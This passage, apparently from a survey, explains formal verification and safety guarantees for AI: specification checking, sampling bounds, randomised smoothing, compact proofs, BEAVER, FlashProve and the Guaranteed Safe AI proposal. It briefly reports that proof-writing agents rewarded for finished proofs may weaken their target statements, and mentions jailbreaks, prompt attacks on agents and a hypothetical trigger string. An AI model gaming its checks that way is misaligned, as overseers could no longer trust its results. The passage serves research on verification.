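In a round-trip check, a second model translates the formal statement back into English, and a person or another model compares the result with the original. This can reveal a missing hypothesis or a swapped quantifier. For Kimina's theorem, the translation might be "if x is a natural number and 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51", and the reader would have to notice that the original did not say "natural".

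Back-translation can miss some errors. One statement in Zhang and colleagues' study is that a non-empty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The Lean version is false, though it looks like a literal translation, because Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets all the hypotheses without containing the identity. A back-translation would probably still read "closed under products and inverses", like the original.

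A round-trip check is reliable when a program can compare the result with the original exactly. Agarwal and colleagues converted Codeforces tests into Rust values and accepted a conversion only if reversing it reproduced the original file byte for byte. English sentences with the same meaning are rarely identical, so someone has to judge whether they agree.

### Judgement by models and people

Language models can judge many translations cheaply, but they miss errors. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge 191 of its own contracts that tests had shown to be wrong, it approved 49.

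A judge's rejections also become less informative as translators improve. Suppose a judge misclassifies 10 per cent of faithful translations and 10 per cent of unfaithful ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are unfaithful, it rejects 270 of those and 70 faithful ones, so 79 per cent of its rejections are correct. If only 10 are unfaithful, it rejects 9 of those and 99 faithful ones, so only 8 per cent of its rejections are correct. Zhang and colleagues use this calculation to explain why most of the newest models' rejected translations turned out to be acceptable.

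Of these checks, only human review can draw directly on what people wanted, but reviewers disagree. Three experts gave the matrix statement grades of 10, 5 and 2, where a higher grade means a more faithful translation. Any two reviewers agreed on only 70 to 75 per cent of the 69 translations that the GPT-5.2 judge had rejected. The majority also approved a translation that omitted the hypothesis a ≤ b, without which the statement is false.

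Failed proofs can help reviewers find errors in a specification. In *KVerus* (2026), a tool repeatedly failed to prove that a locking step in an operating system preserved the required conditions. The specification was incorrect, and repairing it took human judgement. Failed proofs don't expose a specification that demands too little, because its proof succeeds. Tolmach and Klaus (*The proof is in the spec*, 2026) add that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove.

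Established reference contracts can contain errors. Wang and colleagues selected 61 suspicious-looking references from their set of 762, and reviewers found probable defects in 36 of the 61. One was the contract for a function that returns the smallest number in a list. It required the result to be no larger than any element but did not require it to be in the list, so it would have accepted −1,000 for a list of positive numbers. All 11 verified contracts that the models had written for this function included the missing requirement, and the comparison had flagged all 11 as different from the reference. After the researchers corrected the reference, Verus proved 10 of the 11 equivalent to it.

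## What can be guaranteed about models too large for a solver?

No current verifier can handle a full-size language model, so a solver cannot prove even a carefully checked formula for one. Researchers can still prove weaker statements about large models. Most of these bound an average instead of covering every input, or apply to a modified version of the model.

### Testing on random samples

Ordinary testing already gives a guarantee of this kind. Suppose a developer draws N inputs independently from some distribution, runs the model on each and sees no failure. If the model fails on a share p of the distribution, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). That limit equals δ when p = ln(1/δ)/N. So, with confidence 1 − δ,

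failure rate < ln(1/δ)/N.

For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so 3,000 clean samples give a bound of about 0.1 per cent on the failure rate. The bound doesn't depend on the model's size. "95 per cent confidence" means that a model with a failure rate above the bound would pass the test at most one time in 20.

The bound assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use, that someone can recognise a failure, and that the developer finalised the model before drawing the samples. A developer who repairs the model after a failure needs new samples, because the repair may work only on the old ones.

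Even when these assumptions hold, the bound can be too weak. With a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, a service that answers 10 million requests a day could fail on 10,000 of them. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million samples without a failure, and a person or a program has to judge every one.

An attacker breaks the assumption about the distribution by choosing the inputs. The trained maximum network from the first section fails in less than 4 per cent of its input square, but an attacker can make it fail by entering (10, 0). In a language model the failures can be far rarer. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains one string of ten random letters. There are about 141 trillion such strings, so random tests will almost certainly miss it. The bound on the average failure rate still holds, but it doesn't protect against someone who knows the string.

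A change in conditions has a similar effect. Suppose a stop-sign detector misses 30 per cent of snow-covered signs and no others, and one test image in 10,000 shows snow. The detector would pass a test with 3,000 samples about nine times out of ten, but in a week of heavy snow it would miss nearly a third of the signs.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing covers every input within a set distance of a given one, as local robustness does, but it does so for a modified model. Let f be any classifier. The smoothed classifier g adds random noise to every number in the input x, runs f on the result, and returns the label that f is most likely to give:

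g(x) = the label c for which the probability that f(x + noise) = c is largest.

The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose f gives the most likely label with probability at least pA, and every other label with probability at most pB. Then g gives the same label to every input within a straight-line distance

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.98) is about 2.05 and Φ⁻¹(0.02) is about −2.05. If σ is 0.5 and f labels 98 per cent of the noisy copies "dog", the certified radius is about 1.03.

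The formula works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap, so the probability of "dog" can fall only by a limited amount. It falls most if f has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, but even then "dog" remains the most likely label up to the distance R. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved that this guarantee is tight, meaning that no larger radius holds for every f with the same probabilities.

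Since the method only has to run f, it can handle much larger networks than a solver can. Cohen and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, when no other certified method was feasible there. Their classifier was correct and certified for 49 per cent of images at a radius of 0.5. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, this radius allows one value to change by half its range, or all 150,528 values to change by only about a third of one brightness step each.

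The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, so a developer who certifies g and then deploys the base classifier f has no guarantee. It holds only with high probability, because it relies on an estimate of pA from running f on many noisy copies of the input. It guarantees that the label stays the same within the certified region, even if that label is wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses this to measure an attack by the size of the region in which g certifiably gives the wrong label.

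Sampling also limits the radius. Even if f labels all 100,000 noisy copies "dog", we can conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence only that pA is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Doubling that radius with the same σ would take about 500 trillion copies. More noise increases the radius but also obscures the image. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several results that point to an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and robustness. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) names running time as the main weakness, since g must run f many times for every prediction as well as every certificate.

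### Checking the work of an untrusted learner

Random samples show how often a hypothesis is wrong, but not whether another would be wrong less often. Suppose a bank pays a company to find the best rule of the form "approve the loan if income is at least t". The company returns t = 40,000, which misjudges 11 per cent of applicants. Perhaps no threshold does much better, or perhaps the company stopped searching too early.

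Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff formalised this problem in 2021. They used an interactive proof, an exchange in which an untrusted prover tries to convince a verifier. The verifier has some labelled examples of its own, and the protocol has to meet two requirements with high probability:

- If the prover is honest, the verifier accepts a hypothesis whose error is within ε of the lowest in the class.
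- Whatever a dishonest prover sends, the verifier does not accept a hypothesis with a larger error than that.

In the bank's case, the company could point to two groups of applicants, those who earn less than 30,000 but repay their loans and those who earn more but default. Each group makes up 10 per cent of all applicants. A threshold of 30,000 or less approves everyone in the second group, and a higher one rejects everyone in the first. Every threshold therefore misjudges at least 10 per cent of applicants, and the company's rule is within one percentage point of the best. To confirm this, the bank only has to check the three percentages on its own examples.

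With a single threshold, verification saves the bank few examples, because the bank could learn the rule itself from only a few. The saving grows with the complexity of the class. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that learning a rule with d separate thresholds takes a number of examples proportional to d, while verifying one takes roughly √d. Ignoring constant factors, a rule with 10,000 thresholds takes 10,000 examples to learn and 100 to verify. Checking a table of proportions that someone else has compiled takes fewer examples than compiling it. But Goldwasser and colleagues also found a class for which verification takes almost as many examples as learning.

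Later work extended these results. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) constructs protocols for further classes of functions with true-or-false inputs. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) credits Mutreja and Shafer with a 2022 extension to more general statistical algorithms.

The guarantee holds against every possible prover, but it covers only the average error and assumes that the bank's examples resemble its future applicants. Even the best rule in the class may be a bad one. For a large neural network, the prover would have to show that no other setting of the weights does much better, and the argument with two groups of applicants has no obvious counterpart.

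### Proofs based on how a model works

A compact proof bounds a model's accuracy by using an explanation of how the model computes its answers. The explanation comes from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network into an algorithm that people can understand. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer and about 8,300 parameters. A model receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to return the largest. The theorem has the form

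average accuracy over all sequences ≥ b,

where all 64^4 sequences, about 16.8 million, count equally. The result involves no sampling, so it has no confidence level.

Gross and colleagues found that the models give more attention to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4. For the input 7, 20, 19, 21, about 73 per cent of the attention goes to 21, 21 per cent to 20 and 6 per cent to 19. The model mostly copies 21, so 21 gets the highest score.

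A proof can use this structure to skip most of the sequences. The attention layer takes a weighted average of the numbers' contributions, and an average cannot be worse than the worst value in it. For example, the model must answer the sequence 5, 9, 30, 12 correctly if it answers correctly on every sequence that ends in 12, has 30 as its largest number and uses at most one of 5 and 9 in the remaining places. The proof therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers.

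Even shorter proofs also avoid checking every combination of three numbers. They bound the parts of the model separately and assume the worst case for each. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 2^47 (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% |
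| Avoid combinations of three numbers | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Same, without the averaging trick below | 2^21 (2 million) | 34.9% |

The averaging trick reduces the precision lost by bounding parts separately. Suppose one part contributes 0 in case A and 10 in case B, while another contributes about 10 in case A and about 0 in case B. The total is always about 10, but adding the two separate minimums gives only about 0, because it combines case A for the first part with case B for the second. The trick first moves the second part's average for each case into the first part, which then contributes 10 in both cases. Only the second part's small deviations from those averages still need a separate worst-case bound. To use the trick, researchers have to understand the model well enough to know which quantities vary a lot and which hardly vary.

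Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs gave looser bounds. Among proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be tighter when the explanation matched the model more closely. Compact proofs can therefore also test explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them for assessing an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

Random testing measures accuracy far better here. If a model makes 8 errors on 10,000 random sequences, its accuracy is above 99.8 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The proof with 34 million operations gives a certain bound rather than a probabilistic one, but it does not rule out failures on as many as 787,000 sequences.

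The biggest obstacle to larger models is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, the part of the weights that no explanation covers. Suppose 100 unexplained terms each add or subtract 0.01. If the signs are random, the total is usually about 0.1 in size. Without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for a total as large as 1, and that larger uncertainty carries into the next layer. In one of their attempts, approximating three matrices separately gave an error bound orders of magnitude above the real error, which made the accuracy bound worthless. They suggest that future work might accept heuristic estimates of typical behaviour in place of worst-case bounds.

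### From toy models towards language models

The models that find the largest number have no ReLU units. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a transformer with 512 of them, trained to add two numbers a and b and return the remainder after division by 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. They found that the ReLU layer approximates an integral. Each unit contributes the area of one narrow rectangle under a curve, and the total comes close to

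(2/3)·cos(k(a + b − c)),

where c is a possible answer and k is one of a few frequencies that the network uses. This is largest when c is the correct answer. Yip and colleagues bounded the difference between the rectangles and the integral from the weights alone, without running the 3,481 possible inputs. The bound limits the error of this layer, not the accuracy of the whole model. Its value lies in the method, since anyone could run all 3,481 inputs in a moment.

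In these studies, people had to work out each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity in many layers of a model as a combination of a few features. The proof follows the crosscoder's error through the model:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error,

where K limits how much the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 3 and each layer adds a new error of 0.01, the bound after ten layers is about 295. The researchers tested crosscoders on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. They obtained useful bounds within individual layers, but not for the whole model.

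Part of the error arises because several features act on the same unit. When the researchers penalised this during training, the strongest feature's average share of a unit's input rose from 30 to 80 per cent, but the crosscoder's reconstruction error also rose by about 20 per cent. They also report that in 2025 Wu and colleagues studied networks that had learned operations from group theory, and that a more detailed explanation gave tighter bounds with proofs of the same length.

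Compact proofs need nearly complete explanations, and two leading interpretability teams have stopped making such explanations their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025 that it was moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that the team now favours work likely to help safety within about 18 months. One reason he gives is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer faults.

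In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, explanations will be easier to find, but a proof would still need a numerical limit on everything the explanation leaves out. The bounds for small models become loose at this step.

### Bounding what a language model will write

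Checking a language model on every prompt is impractical. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that building models whose outputs change only slowly with their inputs is unlikely to solve the problem. Bounds on the rate of change grow too loose from layer to layer, and enforcing them would prevent the sharp switches of attention between words that many algorithms require.

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, fix the prompt instead. A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these. BEAVER uses them to bound the probability that the reply passes a given check, such as "contains no leaked email address". For a simplified prompt, it might work as follows:

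1. It runs the model once. The first token is "Sorry" with probability 0.6, "ann" with probability 0.3, and something else with probability 0.1.
2. It extends the most likely beginning, "Sorry". The reply ends there with probability 0.9. This reply passes the check, so at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 54 per cent of the probability belongs to acceptable replies.
3. It extends "ann". With probability 0.8, the reply continues with the rest of a leaked address and ends. At least 0.3 × 0.8 = 24 per cent therefore belongs to violations.

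The probability of an acceptable reply must now lie between 54 and 76 per cent. Further steps narrow this range, and the bounds are valid whenever the search stops. Wadhwa and colleagues proved that always extending the most likely unfinished reply is the fastest way to settle every reply above a chosen probability.

The BEAVER paper reports tests on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, far more than any network in the verifier competition. Each of the three tasks had 300 prompts, with replies limited to 16 or 32 tokens. A prompt counted as risky if acceptable replies had a total probability below 90 per cent, and as safe otherwise. In a test for toxic language, BEAVER certified 279 prompts as risky and one as safe for Llama-3.3-70B, and could not classify the other 20. For Qwen3-4B, it certified 54 as risky and 142 as safe. Each prompt took about two minutes.

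A prompt labeled "safe" here may still produce a violation one time in ten. BEAVER also leaves many very unlikely replies unexamined, and the computation it needs grows quickly with the length of the reply. The check itself can be a learned model. For toxicity it was a classifier called Detoxify, so the bounds concern what Detoxify classifies as toxic, as with the learned specifications described earlier.

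Wadhwa and colleagues found that BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method based on sampling. That method also had to produce bounds that were certain, so it could count only the probability of the distinct replies it had drawn. Ordinary statistical testing would do much better. For Llama-3.3-70B, violations accounted for more than three quarters of the probability on average in the toxicity test, and 20 random replies to a typical prompt would almost certainly reveal the risk. BEAVER's advantage is that its bound is certain for the prompt it examines.

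To make claims about many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 300 prompts for each task from a distribution they defined by combining ordinary requests with adversarial instructions. In the email task, they concluded with 95 per cent confidence that, for each of the five models, at least 42 per cent of the distribution is risky. This bound does not cover attackers who write other kinds of prompts.

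BEAVER was also applied to two models that write out their reasoning before answering. The analysis covered cases from a programming task where the code drafted in the reasoning passed a security check. BEAVER still certified the final answer as risky in 22 per cent of these cases for one model and 49 per cent for the other, a problem that someone who read only the reasoning would have missed.

### Proving which model replied

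A result about a model's weights is useful to customers only if the company runs those weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that uses cryptography to let customers check this. The company commits to a model, which fixes the weights without publishing them. For each reply, the company produces a short proof that the committed model generated that reply. A customer could detect whether a routing service had secretly substituted a cheaper model or an attacker had changed the reply.

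FlashProve works with far larger models than any verifier of behaviour. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that it handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, at 110 tokens per second on a single GPU. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. FlashProve can work at this scale because each proof concerns one computation that has already taken place. The proof establishes where a reply came from, and is equally valid whether the reply is harmful or harmless.

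## Could proofs guarantee that advanced AI systems are safe?

Some researchers want developers of advanced AI to prove that their systems will not cause harm in the world. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably safe systems* that building systems that provably meet human requirements is the only guaranteed path to safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named the general approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and gave its usual definition.

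Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in dangerous systems. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade.

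### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI itself. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, which other people can check, that the AI meets the specification in every world the model allows. For a proposed action a, the certificate might prove

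∀w ( w ∈ W ⇒ outcome(w, a) is acceptable ),

where W is the set of possible worlds. Most formulas in the earlier sections limit a network's output. This one limits what happens after the output, as the proof about the following car did. There, the equations of motion were the world model and "never hit the car ahead" was the specification.

For Dalrymple and colleagues, the certificate can be a proof of absolute safety, a proved upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that becomes exact as the computer does more work.

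They rank world models from level 0, where there is no model, to level 5, where the guarantee holds in all possible worlds and needs no model. A simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1. Level 3 is for models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is for models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from level 0 to level 7. A logical formula containing learned predicates, such as the stop-sign detector, is at level 4. A level 7 specification would encode everything that humans might want in every context.

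Two organisations took up parts of the proposal. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 paper, founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build an AI that estimates how likely an action is to cause harm and can block it. By late 2026, the verifier had advanced more than any other part of the proposal, mainly because AI companies had trained models that can write very long proofs. World models of people and societies had not made similar progress.

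### Can anyone define harm?

Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a specification that defines "harmful". Whether advice causes harm depends on who follows it and on their circumstances, and people disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The specification could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs.

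Their main reply is that many systems can use a narrower condition. For an AI that designs medicines, the specification could limit how dangerous a molecule may be. For a self-driving car, it could combine traffic rules with a ban on collisions. Developers could also use general mathematical definitions of harm, which compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. They could require a system to satisfy several definitions at once, in case one is wrong.

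This reply works for systems with one task. A general assistant gives medical, legal and personal advice, and a separate condition for each topic would leave some cases uncovered. Learned predicates could cover those cases, but then the guarantee would be only as reliable as the predicates, as with the stop-sign detector.

### Can anyone model people and their bodies?

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that models of people and biology are too inaccurate to support proofs about the most serious threats. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that nobody is likely to build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They propose allowing for a whole set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what people will do.

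Suppose a robot arm operates in a workshop with people and takes half a second to stop. A proof that the arm never hits anyone can assume that workers move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, instead of predicting where they will go. A worker can cover 1 metre in the time the arm takes to stop, so the arm has to start braking while everyone is still at least 1 metre beyond the farthest point it could reach before stopping.

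The same method fails for a chatbot. Whatever a reply says, a person might harm someone after reading it. If the world model allows everything a person might do, no reply passes the check, and ruling out some actions still requires someone to predict what people will do.

Dalrymple and colleagues make two further replies to the complaint about inaccurate models. First, the verifier can take the inaccuracy into account. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

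(1 − ε)^n.

With ε = 0.000001 and one step per second, that gives about 92 per cent for one day and 55 per cent for a week. The calculation is sound, but it requires knowing ε. Engineers can measure ε for a machine that repeats the same task, but not for situations that have never occurred, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create many of those.

Their other reply is that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean the world is predictable enough to model. But a plan needs to work only once, and whoever carries it out can correct it along the way, whereas a proof of safety has to cover every way the AI could cause serious harm.

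Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that any method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, so the objection would apply to all of them. It does apply to every method meant to guarantee safety. Monitoring and repair offer weaker assurance, but they can still reduce harm when nobody has an accurate model of the world.

### Initial conditions and the laws of physics

Even a perfect model of how the world changes can't predict what will happen without data on the world's current state. Dickson argues that nobody can measure these initial conditions well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that we can't work out from physics alone whether a molecule is poisonous, because the answer depends on facts about human cells. They suggest inferring such facts from data and making cautious assumptions about whatever remains uncertain.

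For example, a pump might deliver a drug that is safe below 10 milligrams per litre of blood to adults who have between 4 and 6 litres. If we ignore how fast the body removes the drug, a cautious proof assumes 4 litres and permits doses below 40 milligrams. A patient with 6 litres may get too little, but none gets too much. The proof still doesn't guarantee safety for a patient with an unknown allergy, because the model doesn't include allergies, and cautious assumptions only help with uncertain quantities that someone thought to include.

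*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a more basic doubt from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. This seems the weakest of the objections. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are extremely accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. Errors in physics also played no part when the ACAS Xu aircraft came within 254 feet of each other.

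### Proving an action safe instead of a network

The largest networks in the verifier competition have thousands of times fewer parameters than current language models, and compact proofs lose precision even on models with one layer. The proposal would be unlikely to work if guaranteed safety required a proof about a language model's weights.

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that even an AI nobody understands could be made to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. The verifier then checks the action using a proof that doesn't involve the AI's weights. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow this approach. In the workshop, a planner of any size could propose a movement for the arm, together with a proof that the arm keeps the required distance. If the proof is wrong, the verifier rejects it and the arm doesn't move.

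This is a good answer to the objection about scale if there is a safe default, such as standing still. But the formula for each action still contains a world model and a definition of "acceptable", and much faster proof-writing doesn't solve the problems with either.

### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes proofs that Anthropic's model Claude wrote with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal methods. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who worked on the compact proofs in the previous section, helped write the paper. The proofs concern 123 widely used open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use for jobs such as reading a file format.

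The libraries already had fuzz tests. A fuzz test feeds a program enormous numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes. Google runs such tests for open-source projects through its OSS-Fuzz service, and each one enters the library through a small piece of code called an entry point. Claude and the researchers turned the tests into theorems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the property, which for each of the 239 entry points amounts to

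∀s ( s is shorter than 64 MB ⇒ the program, run on s, exits normally ).

"Exits normally" excludes crashes, failed internal checks and memory errors. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

A short proof can cover every possible input to a program. For example, a library might copy a name from a file into 100 bytes of memory. The first byte of the file gives the length of the name, which can be up to 255. If the code doesn't check the length, a name of 200 bytes overwrites 100 bytes of other data. This error is called a buffer overflow, and attackers often exploit it. If the code rejects lengths above 100, the proof needs only the loop invariant that the number of bytes copied so far never exceeds the length, which is at most 100. This holds whatever the name contains, so the proof covers every file.

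Claude worked on the compiled programs, which consist of instructions for the RISC-V processor design, and wrote its proofs for the proof assistant Rocq. Rocq accepted them, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. The work took a few weeks. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that it filled 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). For comparison, Gerwin Klein and colleagues needed about 20 person-years for their 2009 proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel with fewer than 10,000 lines of C.

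While writing the proofs, Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, and prepared repairs. OpenNET gives the example of a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Where Claude repaired the code, the proof covers the repaired version, so anyone who still runs the old one has no guarantee. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes, along with the specifications of targets that Claude could not verify.

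Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression method zlib follows the published standard. This is a much stronger guarantee than the absence of crashes, because a decompression library that returned an empty file for every input would never crash and would satisfy the formula above.

### What the no-crash proofs leave out

The proofs apply to a mathematical model of the machine in which each program runs as a single thread, contains all the code it needs, has a fixed amount of memory and interacts with a simplified version of Linux. They don't cover errors that arise when several threads run at once, when a program loads other code while running, or when the hardware malfunctions. They also don't cover library functions that the entry points never call.

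The software that verified code depends on can also have bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified version of zlib revealed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. Proofs about compiled code reduce this risk because they do not have to assume that the compiler works. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a reason for working with machine code, and announces a proof that covers a complete Linux program for x86 processors, the type in most PCs and servers. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but warns that people mean very different things when they call software "formally verified".

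In November, Google DeepMind went beyond proofs about crashes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs about libsignal, the code that the messaging app Signal uses to encrypt messages. The properties proved include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot decrypt earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which lets a conversation become secret again after a theft. AI agents wrote roughly 6.5 million lines of Lean proof about the unmodified machine code.

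These proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions that readers have to trust. That is one line for every 250 lines of proof, but it is still a long document, and a mistake in it could make the proofs irrelevant. Tolmach and Klaus conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.

All these proofs, including the ones Claude wrote about libraries, are about ordinary programs, and none is about Claude itself. Programmers write a length check for a reason that a proof can reconstruct, but training produces weights without recording why they work. Researchers have to discover the reasons, and whatever they fail to explain loosens the bound they can prove. The number of inputs doesn't explain the difference, since a 64 MB file has vastly more possible contents than a typical prompt. There is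 also less to specify in a library. "Does not crash" means the same for an image reader as for a database, but a language model can run without crashing and still explain how to build a weapon.

### What NIST's theorem proves

Some researchers argue that no proof of safety is possible even in principle. In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) announced a theorem that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. According to NIST, it shows that no fixed set of guardrails is universally robust against attackers who adapt their prompts. The theorem comes from *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026.

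The theorem starts with a policy that blocks some prompts. Vassilev assumes at first that prompts can have any length and that computing power is unlimited. The set of blocked prompts is then infinite, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by putting a harmless sentence in front of it. A checker C receives a statement T and a proposed proof p, and returns 1 only if T is true and p proves it. The theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement T such that

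C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p.

In other words, every checker misses some truth. The name T suggests a statement such as "this prompt is harmful", but the proof uses a different one:

T = "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits".

This concerns how far a computer could compress the prompt. The argument, which follows a 1974 paper by Gregory Chaitin, goes like this:

1. There are finitely many programs of at most n bits, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many blocked prompts, T is true for infinitely many of them.
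2. Write a program that goes through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt x for which the checker accepts a proof of T.
3. This program contains the number n, which takes only about log2(n) bits to write, plus a fixed amount of code. For a large n, the program is much shorter than n bits.
4. If it ever output a prompt x, a program shorter than n bits would have produced x, so T would be false. But the checker accepts only true statements. The program therefore never finds a proof, although T is true for infinitely many prompts.

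For example, writing n = 1,000,000 in binary takes 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 100,000 bits, the whole program is far shorter than a million bits, so the checker can never prove that any particular blocked prompt needs more than a million bits.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from the proof. The proof covers only prompts that the policy blocks, and the checker's failure concerns their compressibility, which a guardrail does not need to know. Suppose a bank's chatbot accepts 50 fixed questions from a menu and blocks everything else. The set of blocked prompts is infinite, so the theorem applies. But the bank can read all 50 answers, and no other prompt reaches the model.

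Vassilev gives a second theorem for real models, which accept prompts of limited length, but its proof has a further problem. A window of a million tokens holds roughly 4 million characters, or 32 million bits. A program can output any prompt that fits in this window by containing it, so no such prompt needs a program much longer than 32 million bits. But the argument works only if n is larger than the length in bits of the search program, which includes the checker. A neural network checker with a billion 16-bit parameters takes up 16 billion bits, so n must be larger than that. T is then false for every prompt that fits in the window, and a checker that never accepts T has made no mistake. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem, although the statement in the theorem is supposed to be true.

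NIST advises organisations to keep searching for new attacks and updating their defences, which is sensible whether or not the theorem supports it. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

### A limit on methods, not on every system

Gödel-style results show that no single method can settle every question of certain kinds, but they leave open whether a proof exists for a particular system. For example, a loop that counts from 0 to 5 clearly stops, even though no program can decide for every other program whether it will stop. Similarly, no method can decide whether an arbitrary program ever crashes, but Claude settled the question by proof for the 239 entry points, under the stated limits. Engineers also don't need a method that works for every design, because they can choose designs that are easy to verify.

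*The Alignment Trap* (2025) goes further than Vassilev and argues that no system can be both AI and "safety-critical" in the traditional engineering sense, because safety engineering depends on listing the possible situations and people use AI precisely where that is impossible. The ACAS Xu networks are a counterexample. They are learned and safety-critical, and Bak and Tran proved that a version with rounded inputs and limited speeds avoids every near-collision in their model. The argument is stronger for general assistants, because nobody can list all the situations they might face. One remedy in *The Alignment Trap* is to limit a system's capabilities until verification is feasible, roughly as Bak and Tran did by restricting the aircraft's speed.

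### Proofs about the software around a model

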